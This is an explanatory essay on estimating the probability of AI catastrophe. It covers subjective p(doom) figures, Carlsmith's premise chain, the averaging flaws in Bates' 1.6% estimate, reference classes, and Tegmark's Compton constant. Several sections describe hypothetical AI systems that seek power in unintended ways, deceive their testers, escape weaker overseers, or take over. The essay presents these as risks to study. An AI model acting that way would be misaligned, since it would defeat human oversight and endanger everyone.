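# How likely is a catastrophe from advanced AI? Cheap and unintended routes, subjective estimates and their critics

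## What a probability of AI catastrophe means

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The term began as an inside joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, and became widely known in 2023. AI researchers and executives now give estimates from almost zero to almost 100%.

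On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. PBS quoted Coxon as saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three statements.

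Little of this was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, but this time the audience was larger. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024, and senators of both parties responded within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg also argues that the view count is not evidence for or against the warning, because repeated exposure spreads true and false warnings equally well. Critics quickly suspected marketing or ideology. To judge whether Hubinger's 10% is sincere or right, we first need to know what sort of number it is.

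### Degrees of belief and measured frequencies

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone believes a claim. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $10 gives the event a probability of 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1 against. Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so a probability of 0.1 for extinction only means that the person finds it about as credible as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten.

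The prices must also be consistent with each other. Someone who assigns a 10% probability to extinction within a decade and 95% to no extinction would pay $105 for two tickets, one on each outcome. Exactly one ticket would pay $100, so they would lose $5 whatever happened. Under the subjective theory, probabilities only have to be consistent in this way. They do not have to match any ratio in the world, and Cosmos Institute bases its case against p(doom) on this point.

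A measured frequency does have to match such a ratio. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. No such records exist for civilizations that built superintelligence, so Hubinger's 10% has a very different basis from Graunt's 36%, even though both are written as percentages. Confusing the two kinds of number probably explains some of the alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares the public's experience to hearing Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff, whereas inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for very great uncertainty about something unprecedented.

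Subjective probabilities can still be tested when a forecaster has made many of them. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, have passed this test over hundreds of predictions. But a single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so one of them happening doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is among the most quoted, said on CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives a probability of AI catastrophe "is really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

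### What a quoted figure leaves open

A p(doom) is incomplete until the speaker specifies the event, the deadline, the cause, and whether the estimate assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. The three Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with one another but made three different claims. Coxon wrote that colleagues believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger referred to the next ten years. Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years.

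The choice of event can more than double a figure. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in that time. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes both. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of a major laboratory gave 25% to human extinction by 2100 and 85% to permanent disempowerment by then, meaning that people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population and permits recovery, and "existential" for harm that does not permit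 recovery. Their list of individual estimates still puts Christiano's 46% in the same column as figures for narrower events, though they caution that the definitions differ.

Deadlines matter as much, and PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* acknowledges that speakers often omit them. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that unaligned AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a single decade. If the danger were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would compound to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a century, while 10% over a century works out at about 1% per decade. Probably neither of them thinks the danger is constant, since most of it would fall around the arrival of superintelligence, so nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing when the speaker expects superintelligence to arrive.

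Causes are usually divided into misuse, in which people turn AI into a weapon, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an important AI system. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that improve themselves. GDN Online noted that Hubinger's post did not explain how those systems would kill anyone. Other estimators give each route its own probability. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* reproduces a breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who gave 13% to a rogue AI system taking sole control of the world by 2100 and 4% to some group of people deliberately doing so using AI. He gave only 1% to a rogue system causing complete extinction, so the 13% is not his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

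### Conditional and overall probability

The assumption about superintelligence causes the most trouble, because it is so often silent. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Take a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2100, and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if somebody does. Write S for the arrival of superintelligence and C for the catastrophe. The overall probability is then

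P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S) + P(not S) × P(C given not S).

The first product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the person ignores routes to catastrophe that don't involve superintelligence, the second product is zero and the overall probability is 10%. If they instead assign a 4% chance to weaker AI causing a catastrophe in a world without superintelligence, the second product is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and the total is 12%.

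So the same person can truthfully answer "20%" or "10%" when a journalist asks for their p(doom). Ord's published figures are close to this example. AI Impacts lists his estimate of 20% for humanity failing to survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than us appears this century, alongside his overall 10% by 2120. The periods don't quite match, so we can't safely divide 10% by 20% and infer that Ord gave superintelligence a 50% chance.

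The split also shows what two people disagree about. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, and thinks it would almost certainly be fatal, also ends up near 10% overall. If both people became sure that superintelligence was coming, the first would move from 10% to 20% and the second to near certainty, though neither would have changed their mind about how dangerous it is. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, is at the low end partly because of the first factor, the chance that superintelligence arrives. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls extinction fears wrong and expects that the present approach will not reach human-level AI "for quite a while". Christiano's warning of September 2026, quoted by Axios, is about what happens "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," and it leaves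 open how likely either condition is.

Some estimators state how their probabilities depend on the amount of alignment work done. In 2019 the researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI does serious harm at 60–70% with no safety effort, 30–40% with a middling effort and 10–20% with the best effort. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that estimators should always give several such figures, because a single figure could come from someone who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe or from someone who thinks it can but won't. That seems right, and it means a p(doom) is partly a forecast of what governments and companies will do after hearing it.

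### Some public estimates

With these gaps in mind, we can compare the best-known figures. Several people stated theirs directly. Hubinger gave his in a post that Newport reproduces in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind spoke in a video testimonial for the nonprofit Palisade Research, which Reuters covered in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his figure to Axios. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy asked for a timeframe before giving a probability, and Fridman chose a hundred years. The sourcing for others is weaker. LeCun's number comes through TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, and Elon Musk's comes mostly through other people's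 reports. AI Impacts inferred Yudkowsky's from a 2022 essay.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | below 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | none |
| Neel Nanda | September 2026 | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | AI systems take over (his earlier wording) | none |
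| Elon Musk | by 2025 | up to 20% | AI systems take over (as Hinton understood him) | none |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2022 | about 100% | human-level or better AI kills "literally everyone" | none |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99.99% or more | superintelligent AI destroys all human civilization | 100 years |

Hardly any two rows of the table concern the same event over the same period, so their order is only a rough ranking of pessimism. Amodei's 25% may well include outcomes that Nanda's 10% leaves out. The highest and lowest estimates also need qualifying. Yudkowsky's side disavows the string of nines that people sometimes attribute to him, and *If Anyone Builds It* calls five nines (99.999%) "an insane degree of confidence". LeCun has more recently called any guess a wild one and said only that doom is much less likely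 than a nuclear holocaust.

Hinton's row shows that several different probabilities are quoted as his p(doom). In an interview that Fortune reported, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI systems "will take over". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the same figure as the chance of human extinction within three decades. Another Fortune article gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humans after superintelligence is developed, which is a conditional probability and could be far higher than the overall one. Hinton also said in 2024 that his personal estimate is above 50%; the lower figure allows for the views of other experts.

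### Cheap and unintentional catastrophes

The figures in the table don't show how cheap a catastrophe would be to cause, or whether anyone would have to intend it. A cheap catastrophe is one that needs little money, few people and no scarce materials. An unintentional catastrophe is one that no person aims at, although an AI system might. Misuse is intended by definition, and Grey and Segerie fear that it may also become cheap, since one motivated person with AI help might do what used to take a team of experts. They write that misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want, can cause harm despite good intentions. Some harms on their list, such as people's gradual loss of influence over an automated economy, require no malicious person or machine.

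Whether a catastrophe is cheap to cause and whether it is intended are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because a lone terrorist with a laptop and a runaway machine both seem to make disaster easy. Cost determines how many people are able to cause a catastrophe, while intention determines how many of those people would have to want one. If a company spent tens of billions of dollars on a superintelligence and then lost control of it, the resulting catastrophe would be expensive and unintended. High prices and scarce materials keep weapons from most would-be murderers, but they would not have prevented this catastrophe. Threats of punishment may deter a poisoner, but they do much less to prevent an honest mistake.

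A route to catastrophe that is both cheap and unintended would be worse than one that is only cheap or only unintended. Suppose, for illustration, that each group running a certain kind of AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of accidentally causing a catastrophe. With five such groups, the yearly risk would be about five in a million. With a million groups whose risks were independent, it would be about 63%.

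## Estimates built by argument

Most of the public estimates came without workings. A few people have shown theirs, usually by dividing the route to catastrophe into steps, estimating each step and multiplying. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Multiplying the probabilities is exact even when the steps influence one another, as long as each probability is estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Any error in the total therefore comes from the estimates or from routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

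### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) applied the rule to the fear that people will lose control of AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. In his scenario, the systems seek power because it helps with almost any objective, though nobody aims at a catastrophe.

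| Claim, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier claims hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
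| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two estimates of 40% lower the total most. On the third claim, Carlsmith expected that developers would find it very hard to remove every tendency to seek power, because they select systems for good behaviour in training without directly choosing or understanding the systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can restrict those. He also expected testing to expose many problems before release, unless a system deceived its testers, and he was unsure how common such deception would be.

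The other 40% is the probability that a very costly accident would lead to the end of human control. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. To do much more damage than that, a misaligned system would need computing power, money, secrecy and probably factories or human helpers, while people tried to stop it. Carlsmith points out that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after its accidents, so a frightened public might also rein in AI. But he also notes that decades of scientific warnings have not solved climate change.

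Carlsmith argued less for some of the other figures. He based the 65% for the first claim on his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not defend, and invited readers to substitute theirs. Someone who is certain of the first claim and accepts his other numbers would put the risk at about 8% (5.1% ÷ 0.65). He gave the second claim a 20% chance of being false, mostly because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that plans. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, cites K. Eric Drexler for the stronger view that advanced AI without goals is both possible and desirable.

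In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the six claims. Fairly small changes would have been enough. For example, probabilities of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to about 10.4%, and none differs from the original by more than 12 percentage points. Carlsmith knew the product was unstable, as his low and high guesses for the claims gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The revised figure is still much lower than it would be if extinction were the default outcome. Bales and colleagues place it between that view and the doubts of sceptics such as David Thorstad.

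### What can go wrong in the chain

Adding premises to an argument tends to lower the product of their probabilities. Suppose a cautious person never gives any step more than 80%. Six steps then multiply to at most 26%, ten to 11% and twenty to about 1%, even if the longer lists describe the same events in finer detail. Correct probabilities would avoid this, because many of the finer steps would be nearly certain once the earlier ones had occurred. Carlsmith suspects that people are generally reluctant to assign such high probabilities.

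A related mistake is to count one obstacle twice. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a many-step estimate of when AI will arrive rather than how dangerous it will be, gave a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms would be developed in time. A commenter objected that this figure already seemed to allow for the many ways complicated projects fail, and that later steps lowered the estimate again for algorithms that ran too slowly.

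To check for this sort of bias, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. He also rewrote it as a case for things going well and got about 95%. He gave these checks little weight because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because someone who estimates the conclusion directly may not notice how many things have to happen first.

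Correlation between steps causes a different difficulty. If two steps each have a 40% chance and always happen together, the chance of both is 40%. Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%, which is wrong because the second probability should be 100% once the first step has happened. Carlsmith's formula allows for correlation because he asked for conditional probabilities throughout, but there is reason to doubt that anyone can estimate them. To estimate his fifth claim, a reader has to imagine a world where power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite warnings, and then ignore how unlikely that world seemed beforehand. Carlsmith concedes that people may not adjust enough, which would make the result too low.

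The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second claim describes, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he is studying, and says he would add a percentage point or two. He excludes catastrophes in which people misuse an AI system that obeys them, so anyone who wants an overall p(doom) has to estimate those separately.

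Some of his doubts point the other way. The scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also notes that he discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who worry about it. He tried to adjust his numbers for both but had no precise way to do so.

### Averages and the 1.6% estimate

The health economist Alex Bates used Carlsmith's chain to argue that the risk is probably much lower than most people who worry about AI believe. He entered his essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. He asked about a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work in general. In his questions, he assumed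 that somebody invents AGI, set no deadline and excluded deliberate misuse.

The average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. The same people's direct estimates of the chance of catastrophe averaged 23.2%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. For each one, he picked a random respondent's answer to each step separately and multiplied the six. His headline average of the 5,000 products was 1.6%. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher.

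Bates attributes the drop to a single low number. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% can't raise the product. This explains why so many of the simulated products were small, but it doesn't show that the overall probability is small, as a simpler case illustrates.

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. For each step separately, you think it equally likely that the true chance is 10% or 90%. There are then four equally likely combinations, with products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Most of the products are low, and the median is 9%. But their ordinary mean is (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) ÷ 4 = 25%, which is exactly what you get by multiplying the mean of the first step, 50%, by the mean of the second. The same holds for any number of independent steps. Writing E for the ordinary mean,

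E(P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ) = E(P₁) × E(P₂) × … × E(Pₙ).

Uncertainty about independent steps therefore spreads out the possible products without changing their mean. To get a lower figure, you have to use a different average. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product, which here is 9%, the same as the median. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability, which gives 12.5% here. All three figures are below 25% because these averages give less weight to the one very dangerous combination.

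Bates later gave the ordinary mean of his simulated products as about 9.6%, six times his headline figure of 1.6%. This is lower than 18.7% because the averages he reported for the individual steps were geometric means of odds, which answers close to 100% can pull above the ordinary mean. Even without the 9.6%, we could tell that 1.6% was too low to be the overall probability, because if 5% of the simulations have a risk of at least 50%, those alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points.

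For most decisions, the ordinary mean is the right average to use. In the two-step example, a ticket that paid $100 if the catastrophe happened would be worth $25, assuming the holder could collect. Anyone who used the median to price the tickets at $9 would lose an average of $16 on each. The mean is also right for a government deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, because the harm it can expect to prevent is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe.

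The geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to pool several people's answers to one question. When Bates used it to pool his respondents' direct answers about catastrophe, he got 23.2%. He got the 1.6% figure only after splitting the question into six, mixing different people's answers and averaging the products.

Mixing the answers also removed any correlation between each respondent's answers. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a misaligned system to be hard to stop. If half the respondents in the two-step example answered 10% to both questions and the other half answered 90% to both, multiplying each respondent's answers would give 1% for the first half and 81% for the second, with a mean of 41%. Shuffling the answers would lower the mean to 25%. When Bates multiplied each real respondent's answers without shuffling, the ordinary mean was about 17.3%, though missing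 answers make the comparison with 9.6% inexact.

Bates borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to ask why we see no alien civilisations. The average can mislead in their problem. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion civilisations or only ours, the average would be about five billion, yet there would be a 50% chance that we were alone. A p(doom) is a probability, like that 50%, so if a coin toss decides whether a risk is 2% or 40%, the overall risk is the average of the two, 21%.

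The spread of the simulations is still useful when somebody can learn more before acting. If research could show whether the risk was nearer 2% or 40%, a government could save money in the first case and take drastic precautions in the second. Bates recommends spending more on research into this question, especially into whether people could contain a misaligned system, and that advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

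### Starting from past cases

A forecaster can also start from how often similar things have turned out badly. These similar past cases form a reference class, which supplies a starting probability, or prior, that the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) supports this approach by citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's observation that the best forecasters typically start from such a base rate. Zach Freitas-Groff believed that nobody had tried this for superhuman AI, and he collected several reference classes. The figures below are his weighted ordinary means for a fifty-year period.

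| Reference class | What he estimated | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | share of other species that it drives extinct | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products such as cars, drugs and meat | share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
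| Asteroids, supernovae, biological warfare and other alleged threats | chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's priors for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The highest prior is more than a thousand times the lowest. The means ranged from about 0.03% to 4%.

Freitas-Groff separately estimated how much of humanity's present resources AI would control. He drew partly on the shares that governments and corporations now hold, and partly on the land and living matter that humans have taken over from other species. This produced priors from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. AI control of resources need not be a disaster, and extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so he places the existential risk somewhere between his figures for extinction and those for resource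 control. Both of Carlsmith's estimates for 2070 would fall in that range, but it is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence.

Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. A pessimist will choose the effect of humans on other species, and an optimist will point to all the predicted disasters that never came. Whoever lists the cases within a class also has a great deal of control over the estimate. For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff started from a standard assumption of near-ignorance about the frequency (a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5). If n threatening inventions have appeared without causing extinction, the estimate for the next one is then 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). A list of seven inventions gives about 6% and a list of eighty gives about 0.6%, which are close to the ends of his range for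 this class. The historical record cannot correct the starting assumption, since nobody would be alive to record the first extinction.

Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. His own highest figures depend heavily on the comparison with species. Carlsmith finds that comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build. Reference classes can't settle how much weight these differences deserve, even setting aside the more general objection that superintelligence belongs to no reference class. Freitas-Groff offers his priors as a starting point and encourages readers to adjust them.

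### The Compton constant and the Trinity test

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, wants companies to do more than offer judgments. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that those building superintelligence "have to calculate the percentage" for losing control of it. He and three of his students named this probability the Compton constant in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project who had supposedly made a similar calculation before the first nuclear test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models supervision as a contest between weaker overseers and a more capable system, and estimates how often the overseers lose.

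Tegmark told the Guardian that his own calculation had given 90%. The newspaper describes this as the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, whereas the Compton constant is the probability that such an AI escapes control. Under both definitions, the figure applies only if somebody builds such a system, and an escape might not end in existential catastrophe, so the 90% isn't an overall p(doom).

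The constant also covers only one attempt at supervision. Tegmark and his students point out that the risk compounds with each attempt. Companies could therefore reduce the danger by making fewer risky attempts as well as by making each one safer.

Tegmark's calculation makes its assumptions explicit, but its 90% is not a measurement, because no one has observed a superintelligence under supervision. The result depends on how well the model's contests represent that situation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats the model's output as an estimate of the real probability only when researchers evaluate it in more realistic settings, and acknowledges that experts disagree on the value.

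The historical comparison is weaker than it sounds. Before the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists had wondered whether the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The famous odds come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton. According to Buck's account, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower.

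Later writers changed the number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives one in three million, as does the Guardian. Tegmark and his students, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000, which is ninety times as high.

After another scientist revived Buck's figure in 1975, Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

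The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated how fast fusion in heated air would produce energy and how fast the air would lose it as radiation. Even on very generous assumptions about the temperature, the losses exceeded the gains, so any reaction would die out. Their calculation gives a safety margin, the ratio of losses to gains, but not a probability of disaster.

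Some doubt remained about whether the physics was right. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and they recommended further work. Time reported that Bethe himself had once used milder language, telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Someone could have turned that doubt into a subjective probability, but there is no good evidence that anyone did before the test. If Compton did mention three in a million, it was probably the most risk he would accept.

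Nobody has an equivalent of that energy balance for superintelligence. A company that followed Tegmark's advice would have to publish a probability along with its assumptions about how a system that does not yet exist would respond to supervision.

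## Whether a catastrophe could be cheap

Physicists worried about igniting the atmosphere only because the United States was paying for an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, so only a project backed by a rich government could have run the same risk. A catastrophe that one person could cause for a few thousand dollars would be much harder to prevent.

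The cost of a catastrophe is the cost of working out how to cause it plus the cost of carrying it out. Working it out may be very expensive but only has to happen once, since anyone can copy instructions. Carrying it out takes money, people, materials and time at every attempt. The basic principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades, yet only nine countries have the weapons, partly because the nuclear material is so hard to make. AI could make working it out much cheaper by doing the research. It would make carrying it out cheaper if it replaced hired experts or found a method that used only common materials.

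People already bring potentially dangerous research to AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a proposal that could have made a virus more harmful, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Anthropic added that such research can also lead to better vaccines, so the request may have been innocent. A malicious user would still have needed a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

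### Easy nukes

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could release the energy of the atom by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He called this thought experiment "easy nukes". No such device works. But physicists had to study the atom to learn that a nuclear bomb needs rare materials, and if they had found that glass and metal were enough, they could not have undone the discovery.

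Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided black balls mainly by luck, since nobody can check a ball's colour before drawing it or put it back afterwards.

A rough calculation shows how much easy access to such weapons matters. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. Out of eight billion people, that is 8,000 attackers. If each killed 100,000 people, 800 million would die, a tenth of humanity. In our world, those 8,000 people can't get nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's world, governments would have to control glass, metal and batteries or watch everyone closely, and he argued that very intrusive policing might be the only thing that worked.

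How hard it is to cause mass destruction therefore depends on physical facts that nobody chose. But Bostrom's story gives no reason to think that the urn contains a black ball. The easy nukes he imagines would probably leave survivors in remote places, since each one destroys only a city.

### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could, without arousing suspicion, follow simple instructions to build a device that destroys the world. He calls such instructions a "recipe for ruin". He also asks what the cheapest such recipe would cost.

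Using an oracle separates the question of whether a recipe exists from the question of whether an AI system could find it. People often argue about the two together. The first depends on physics and on the tools people already have, so someone who doubts that AI will ever have godlike abilities can still answer it. The second matters only if the recipe exists.

Nielsen uses Ice-9, a fictional form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, to answer the objection that destroying the world must take an enormous amount of energy, more than a teenager could afford. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and turns any ordinary water it touches into more Ice-9. One crystal dropped in the sea would freeze all the oceans. Because the process spreads by itself, whoever dropped the crystal would have to pay only for that crystal, however much damage followed.

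Something a little like this happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen. The oxygen was very likely poisonous to much of the other life on Earth and caused a mass extinction. Nielsen suggests that fire, which also spreads by itself, might have come close to being a recipe for ruin if the air had contained much more oxygen, and that we are safe from it mostly by chance.

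None of these examples is a recipe that anyone could use. Nielsen has asked many people his questions and found that their intuitions differ widely, though quite a few scientists with broad knowledge of technology think such recipes are plausible. Their opinion is weak evidence, because they have no more experience of world-ending devices than anyone else. Nielsen himself warns that a compelling story can be false.

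### Why the failure to find one is weak evidence

Some people reply that if Ice-9 were possible, it would already have formed by accident. Water molecules have been colliding in the oceans for billions of years, and the oceans are still liquid. Nielsen accepts that Ice-9 is therefore very unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years. But a fairly simple arrangement of molecules could be possible to design even if it is too improbable to have ever formed by chance.

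Suppose a recipe has 40 steps, with ten options at each step, and only one of the 10⁴⁰ combinations works. Trying a trillion combinations every second since the Earth formed would have covered about one in 70 billion of them. A designer who understood what each step did could choose the options one at a time.

The same reasoning applies to human research. Let p be the probability you gave to a recipe existing before you looked at the record, and s the probability that people would have found it by now if it did. After learning that nobody has found one, you should give its existence a probability of

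p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ps).

Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that a cheap way to cause a catastrophe exists. If past searches had a 5% chance of finding it, their failure lowers the estimate to about 19%. If they had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to about 2%. The argument depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Governments have spent heavily on weapons research, but they want weapons that spare their own side and have had little reason to look for one that kills everybody.

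This only keeps the starting probability from being lowered. It doesn't establish what that probability should be, and my 20% would be as arbitrary as anyone else's.

Even if a recipe exists, an AI system might not find it. Nielsen describes three barriers to discovery. Some problems may be too hard for any mind to solve in a reasonable time. Others need expensive equipment, as when physicists had to build a huge particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson. And many need experiments, because thinking alone can't reveal facts that depend on history, such as how the human body happens to work.

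Reasoning without experiments is most productive where scientists already have very accurate theories. Mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, without a laboratory. But Nielsen knew of nobody who had derived the ordinary equations of fluid flow from quantum theory, even though water obeys both. He expects superintelligence to make many discoveries by thought alone. If he is right, a recipe based on well-understood physics could appear with little warning, whereas a biological one would probably require laboratory work that other people might notice.

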